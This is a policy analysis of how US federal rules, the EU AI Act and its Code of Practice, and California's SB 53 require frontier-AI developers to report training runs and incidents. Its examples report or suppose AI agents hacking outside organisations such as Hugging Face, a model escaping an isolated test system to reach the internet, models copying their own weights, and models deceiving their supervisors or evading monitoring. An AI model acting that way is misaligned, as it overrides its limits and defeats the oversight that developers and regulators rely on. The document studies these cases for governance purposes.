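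OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month without publishing its training compute. By the pattern Transformer describes, GPT-4 used about 10^25 operations and GPT-4.5, half a generation later, used about ten times as many. That would put GPT-4.5 near 10^26 operations, and quite possibly above. GPT-5 could be above or below 10^26.

For newer models, the public has little more than a trend from which to estimate training compute. If the largest runs have grown from Grok 3 at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 operations by early 2026, twenty times the old threshold. Most of the leading models of 2026 are presumably above 10^26, but a list of them would be unreliable because developers rarely publish the figure and one flagship, GPT-5, has already fallen below the trend.

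Such estimates are loose because they depend on how long the developer trains and how much of the chips' rated speed it gets. For example, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations a second, has a total rated speed of about 10^20. If the developer trains for 60 days at 30 per cent of that speed, the run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. With 100 days at 50 per cent, it uses about 4.3 × 10^26, and with 30 days at 30 per cent, it stays below the threshold. Someone who knew the exact number of chips therefore still couldn't tell whether the run was reportable, whereas the proposed rule would have let officials ask the developer.

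The revocation stopped regular reporting before it had started. Officials had the answers to one survey from early 2024, which must now be badly out of date. They lost the prospect of regular notice of planned runs, beginning with the first year in which several companies would have had to give it.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a new way for officials to examine some models. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other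 "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Officials can test the model themselves, whereas section 4.2 of Biden's order gave them only the company's test results. But they get access much later. The Bureau would have had notice of many training runs before they began, while access now comes up to 30 days before a planned release, with no minimum. A model that a company keeps for internal use has no release date. Its developer could still approach the government, but nothing in the timetable prompts it to. The designation also depends only on cyber skills, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but useful to someone making a biological weapon.

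Linklaters notes that because the threshold is classified, developers may not know where it lies until the NSA has made its decision. This makes it harder for a company to plan a launch, but it also helps officials, because a developer who wants to know has to ask, and asking reveals that the model exists.

A company may decline to take part. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some people in the negotiations wanted a mandatory scheme, and that David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, secured a voluntary one with a shorter window. An earlier draft, which Trump pulled on 21 May, reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter point out that the order mentions no consequences for companies that decline, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Linklaters expects participants to be better placed to win government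 contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also pushed for a clause providing that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Commerce could bring back the 2024 survey without contradicting this clause, because a duty to report a training run does not require a company to obtain permission.

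The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but it did not publish the document. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Secrecy may make companies more candid with the officials who test their models. It also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company that has announced nothing took part.

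### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an accord under which each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack or gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. None of these steps includes a report to the government, so if an auditor found that a model had broken into another company's network, the finding would go only to the directors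 under the accord.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards. The accord therefore helps officials indirectly, since it should produce new audit reports whose disclosure a congressional committee or a later law could require.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult AI companies and other groups and report on risks and opportunities. Companies can presumably leave unfavorable test results out of the consultation.

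### Companies' own promises

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reviewed five leading American developers and found that two had voluntarily promised to warn governments about risks from their models. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, a level on the company's own scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five.

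Anthropic's promise is firmer, because the company must decide on a protection level anyway and the notice follows from that decision. But it promises to report only that a model has passed the level, not to hand over the tests. Google DeepMind's promise leaves more to the company's judgement, since it assesses whether a risk is material and unmitigated, and then whether telling the authorities would "facilitate safety of frontier AI". A company that believed it had the problem under control would have no reason to report it. Either company can also drop its promise the next time it revises its policy.

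Four of the five (all except xAI) had agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The information goes to other companies, so a rival may hear of a problem before any official does.

### Bills before Congress

By 1 December 2026 Congress had not passed a reporting or audit law for frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Four proposals come closest to restoring some federal visibility.

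| Proposal | What would reach federal officials | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports, with independent audits of developers | In the House; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days | In the Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA access to the model before release, with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | In the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
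| Anthropic's draft bill | Incident reports to Commerce, and outside evaluators' warnings of imminent risk within 72 hours | Private draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest backing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and OpenAI supports its audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The dispute is over state law, because the bill as introduced would give federal officials more information but stop states from imposing new obligations on incident reports and audits. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic author, published an outline on 19 November that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new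 models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

The Kill Switch Act might not have required a report on the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agent used an unreleased model and began its attack inside a test.

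Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the voluntary access of June 2026 mandatory and extend it to cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

Of the four proposals, only Anthropic's draft is described as requiring anyone other than the developer to warn officials. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered by the Commerce Department would have to report imminent risks themselves. None of the four proposals, as lawyers and reporters have described them, would bring back advance notice of a training run.

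The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Trump can veto what they pass. They can issue subpoenas without his signature, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus. After an AI failure, the caucus intends to ask members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community what happened.

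## The EU AI Act: notifying large models and reporting serious incidents

The European Union has had a reporting law for frontier AI since 2024, while Congress is still debating bills. The AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to notify regulators of those models and to report serious incidents. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

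Companies report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act, wherever the company has its headquarters.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Both duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater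 than 10^25 FLOP.

That is not much by the standards of 2026. At 30 per cent of its rated speed, the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would reach the threshold in just under four days:

10^25 ÷ (0.3 × 10^20) ≈ 330,000 seconds

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to consider updating it or adding tests based on capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

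A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model from theft and report incidents. Meeting all these duties takes much more work than sending a short notice, so a low threshold would burden smaller developers more than a notice requirement alone. If the Commission raises the threshold to spare them that work, it will also stop receiving notice of their models. The US order avoided this problem because its threshold triggered only reporting.

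### The two-week notice

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model has high-impact capabilities or when "it becomes known" that it will have them, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Having these capabilities normally means crossing the compute threshold. Developers can know that a model will cross the threshold before training ends because they allocate the computing in advance, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

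The developer in the earlier American example decided in late April to start a large run in early June and would have had until 15 July to tell Washington. Under Article 52, the two weeks arguably start in late April, when the company commits to the run, which would make the notice due by mid-May. The company could reply that its plan was still provisional in April, and an official would find it hard to prove otherwise without seeing internal messages.

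The notice contains little beyond the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. The US order also required information on security and test results. In Europe, officials get that kind of information separately, and mostly later.

If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model but the Commission learns of it in some other way, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

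A company that trains a model above the threshold only for its own engineers probably still has to give notice. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to Recital 97, which covers a provider's use of its own model. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested.

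### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model doesn't present systemic risks even though it exceeds the threshold. It must support this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the obvious argument is that the model is much less capable than they are. For example, a company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a disappointing model could send the Commission the model's test scores alongside those of the leading models.

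The burden of proof is on the provider, and the model stays in the category unless the provider's arguments convince the Commission. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, and the code's drafters asked for a rapid and reliable procedure. Even a failed challenge would give officials evidence about capabilities that an ordinary notice need not contain.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, test results and number of business users. The EU could use this power for a model like GPT-5, if a successor performed better with less compute, or for a small model distilled from a large one. The US order's interim test had no equivalent power. But the Commission has to know enough about a model to justify designating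 it. A company must also give notice of a model below the threshold if it has high-impact capabilities, but with no compute figure to go by, the company judges this itself. From six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c), which activeMind.legal reproduces in *Article 55*, requires providers of these models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

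Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if a malfunction or other event involving an AI system causes, "directly or indirectly", any of four kinds of harm:

- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** The word "indirectly" makes this broad. If a model gave a doctor the wrong dose and the patient died, the case could qualify even though the doctor made the decision. The provider would probably learn of it only if the hospital complained.
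- **Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure.** Both adjectives have to apply. If an agent disabled a water company's control system for three days and engineers then restored it, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible.
- **Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.** The word "serious" is missing here, so on a literal reading a modest infringement is enough. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and an agent that copied personal data from another company's servers might therefore cause a reportable incident. A provider would have good reason to resist so broad a reading.
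- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The definition does not specify whether data and software count as property, or how large a loss has to be.

Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, applied these tests to an episode in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with their messages, and found that it met none of them. OpenAI reported it anyway. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger case for reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but future incidents may not be.

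All four outcomes are harms that have already happened. If a company's staff catch and stop a model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server, the company has no serious incident to report. The same is true if they find that a model has been deceiving its supervisors for a month without harming anyone. Officials would probably want to know about either case more urgently than about many incidents that meet the definition.

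The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. A system is a model together with the software that makes it usable, such as a chatbot. When another business built the system, the incident happens on that business's premises or among its customers, so the model's provider may hear of it late or never. Businesses that use "high-risk" systems will have to tell the provider about serious incidents, but Hennis notes that this duty starts only on 2 December 2027 for one large group of these systems.

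### "Without undue delay"

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no limit in days. Article 52 allows at most two weeks for notifications. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

A provider can therefore argue about when the delay began and how much of it was "undue". It may need weeks to establish that its agents caused an outage at another company, and a careful investigation is a good reason to wait. But officials may want an incomplete report on the second day if the same agents are still running.

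### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the missing numbers. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and member states have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

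A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. Under Article 55, it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", whereas a signatory can point to the Code. It must report a serious incident without undue delay, but it has not agreed to a fixed deadline. The Commission could judge the company's timing by the Code's deadlines, but would have to defend that choice if the company challenged it.

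### Frameworks and model reports

Signatories must follow the short Article 52 notice with much fuller documents. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, the company must have confirmed a Framework that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The Framework sets out tiers of risk and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Neither the US order nor the Bureau's proposed rule required anything like this forecast. The forecast could alert officials to a dangerous capability well before a compute figure would, but only if it is accurate.

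The company also has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version first. The report covers how the company developed the model, how it uses the model or expects others to use it, why it considers the risks acceptable and what its tests found. It has to mention any use of the model to develop or evaluate other models, which gives officials some information about internal use. For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Officials can use these samples to judge whether the company's summary of the test is fair.

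Model Reports are far more informative than anything the Bureau of Industry and Security was going to receive automatically, but they come late. A company might notify the Commission in May, train its model over the summer and release it in November. During those months the Code requires the company to run lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as set amounts of training compute, but not to send in each result as it arrives. Officials can ask for results, but otherwise they could know for half a year that the model exists and roughly how much compute it uses without seeing any test scores.

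After release, the company must update the Model Report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

### Incident reports under the Code

The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
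|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A signatory could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in also leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The drafters presumably wanted reports of serious break-ins even if no one had yet worked out the damage. However, the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, so it probably cannot extend the legal duty.

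The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers what the company has done and what it recommends the authorities do. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

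Suppose an agent permanently damages a power station's control system on 1 March, and the company discovers on 10 March that the agent was running on its model. The first report is due on 12 March, two days after the discovery and 11 days after the damage. If the company files that day, updates are due by 9 April and 7 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. The AI Office might therefore wait more than four months after the first report for a full explanation of the cause. Because the first deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents badly, and so discovers its model's role later, has more time to report.

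The Code deals with this partly by having signatories monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. A recital in the Safety and Security chapter explains that record-keeping has to start before an incident because the relevant information is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it notices the incident.

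The Act does not mention near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three places where the Code does. Signatories use information about near misses to identify risks, and a near miss can be grounds for reassessing the Framework or updating a Model Report. None of these measures makes a near miss reportable on its own. The AI Office may still learn of one indirectly, because each new version of a Framework comes with a log of what changed and why. For example, if the log said that a company had tightened its test environments after "near misses in June", an official would have reason to ask the company about them.

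Signatories also recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The drafters wanted to remove a reason not to report doubtful cases, and OpenAI's report on the wiki suggests that companies will sometimes report more than they must. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the statement with EU data-protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement does not grant immunity. If a company reports an escape from a badly built test environment, the Commission can investigate the flaws that the report reveals.

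### The first requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over information that the notices and reports leave out, including its compliance documents and anything else needed to assess whether it is following the Act. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can carry out its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

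The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026, probably on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August seems too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the requests had gone out that week.

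One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The other set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. She did not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

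According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". It was probably the first stage of a procedure that can escalate. Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, and that if a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request, after which the company faces a fine.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing the same report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified this, so the claim rests on a single report. It is still plausible, because a company that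 volunteers documents chooses which ones to send.

Officials still need some idea of what to ask. A provider's employees and contractors can now help by writing anonymously to the AI Office's secure whistleblower inbox, which Help Net Security describes in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

### The questions of November 2026

The AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, and Virkkunen described them to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon a few days later. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that all the companies had answered the August requests on safety and that officials were studying the answers. The AI Office was now asking how many incidents had taken place, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU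 AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson also mentioned reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but that its information was incomplete. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and 15 months after the reporting duty took effect, it still had to ask two of the best-known providers how many incidents they had had.

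This does not prove that either company broke the law. Virkkunen told the journalists that providers must always report an incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. A company that had correctly classified ten escapes as minor would have had nothing to file, and the Commission could not tell without asking whether it had had ten escapes or none. ECO also reports that Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. Euronews' description of an "investigation" in October may therefore have been premature.

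The companies will also supply the answers. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. By Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about compute use and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

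Verification takes staff, and in a 2025 statement the drafters of the Code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI development. That seems to have improved, since in November 2026 the AI Office gave an advisory body a review of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

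Some national governments also want more than the Act provides. Under the Act, national authorities receive incident reports only "as appropriate", so a government could learn from a newspaper about an attack on its own companies that EU officials already knew about. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model. Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

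### What outsiders can see

The public sees very little of this. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Readers could learn from such a list that a model is in the category, but not when the provider gave notice, how much compute it used or whether it contested the classification. Article 78 makes the information that providers submit confidential. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

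Some of this secrecy is justified. A full incident report may describe a security flaw that other companies have not yet fixed, and providers would write more guarded reports if they expected competitors to read them. Neither reason applies to the number of notices or incident reports the Commission receives, but Articles 52 and 55 do not require it to publish those totals.

Outsiders have learned about individual reports mainly from the Commission's spokespeople. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki. Hennis notes that the Commission did not disclose when OpenAI had filed the report or under which provision, so outsiders could not judge whether it was late. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems,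 although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. Both incidents were already public when the Commission commented on them.

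## California's SB 53: incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

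SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice. A company can plan a training run, carry it out and test the result without telling California that the model exists. The state may learn of the model from an incident report, a confidential summary of the risks of internal use, or the documents the company must publish when it releases the model.

### Who has to report

Section 22757.11, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same figure used in the 2023 federal order. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing. The law therefore covers a company from the first day of the training run, although nobody at Cal OES would know that the run had begun.

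The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and another 15 per cent of reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model in California, whereas the federal proposal left its status open. The wording may also apply to a company that builds on another developer's model, because it includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out. If a firm took an open model that had needed 9.5 × 10^25 operations and used another 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26.

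A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and send summaries about internal use to the state. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large ones. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could therefore train a model above the threshold and use it only in-house. It would have to send the state only incident reports, and it would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to send them.

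The duty also covers only incidents "pertaining to" a frontier model. The law encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. If GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a lethal incident involving it, although the company's other models make it a large frontier developer. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so Cal OES might not be able to tell whether a company that didn't report an incident had broken the law.

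The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can change the definitions, though an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

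### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds. Three of them require somebody to have suffered harm.

A company must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to California until somebody was hurt as a result. By then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the theft. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights.

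A company must also report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
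- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count. The EU's definition leaves this unclear. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, and neither does harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form or from the federal government's lawful activity.

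These conditions exclude a lot. Thirty separate attacks costing $50 million each would add up to $1.5 billion without any one of them reaching the threshold. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack that cost $2 billion, the developer could argue that a human was supervising the model. The law defines the risk by the size of the harm, so the more natural reading is that the risk materialises only when the harm is that large, and companies' lawyers will surely prefer this reading. A more generous reading is that the risk materialises as soon as the model does the dangerous thing, however small the damage.

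Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control. A single minor injury is enough to require a report, but purely digital damage isn't. An agent that escaped, broke into a hundred companies' networks and caused $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would fall outside both this category and the previous one.

The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This category doesn't require harm, so deception that harms nobody, which the EU AI Act leaves out, is probably reportable in California if the company accepts that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. A model that tried to copy its weights to an outside server without hiding the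 attempt would not qualify, because it deceived nobody.

SB 53 makes an exception for deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Companies test whether models will deceive by tempting them to, and might run fewer of these tests if they had to report each deception to the state. The exception is harder to apply when a model does more than the test invited. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then built a multistep process to reach the wider internet. If it had also deceived Anthropic along the way, the company could have argued that the exception applied because the test was about escaping. A critic could have replied that the researcher had invited only the first escape.

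The legislature narrowed these categories late in the process. The bill's opponents won several changes, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One change limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature also made the bill stricter in at least one respect by lowering the catastrophic threshold, which an earlier analysis by the same committee lists as more than 100 deaths in a July 2025 version.

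Requiring actual harm makes it easier to decide what to report, because staff can usually agree that somebody was injured but could argue at length about whether an event was dangerous. However, an injury is a late sign of a dangerous capability, and the legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public".

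### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police department or a public safety agency, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases.

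The 24-hour rule is of limited use as a warning because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent that is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators but has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 would not require the developer to alert anyone unless the agent had also deceived it, though the developer would presumably do so anyway.

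The report can be short. Cal OES's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The company may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

In the EU power station example, an agent damages the control system, and the company discovers on 10 March that its model was involved. Under the EU rules, its first report is due two days later, with updates to follow. In California, if the company had lost control of the agent and a technician was burned, it would have to report by 25 March, with no updates required. If nobody was hurt and the damage came to $300 million, it would ordinarily not have to report.

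### Summaries of the risks of internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of whether using their frontier models in-house could lead to a catastrophe. This duty has attracted less attention, but Cal OES may well learn more from it. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing.

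This duty applies even without an accident or a release, so a company that never sells its most capable model still has to summarise its assessments of the risk of using it in-house. The EU's Model Report, by contrast, is due around the time a model reaches the market. California's duty also covers internal use of models already on sale, such as when engineers let the public version of a chatbot edit training code.

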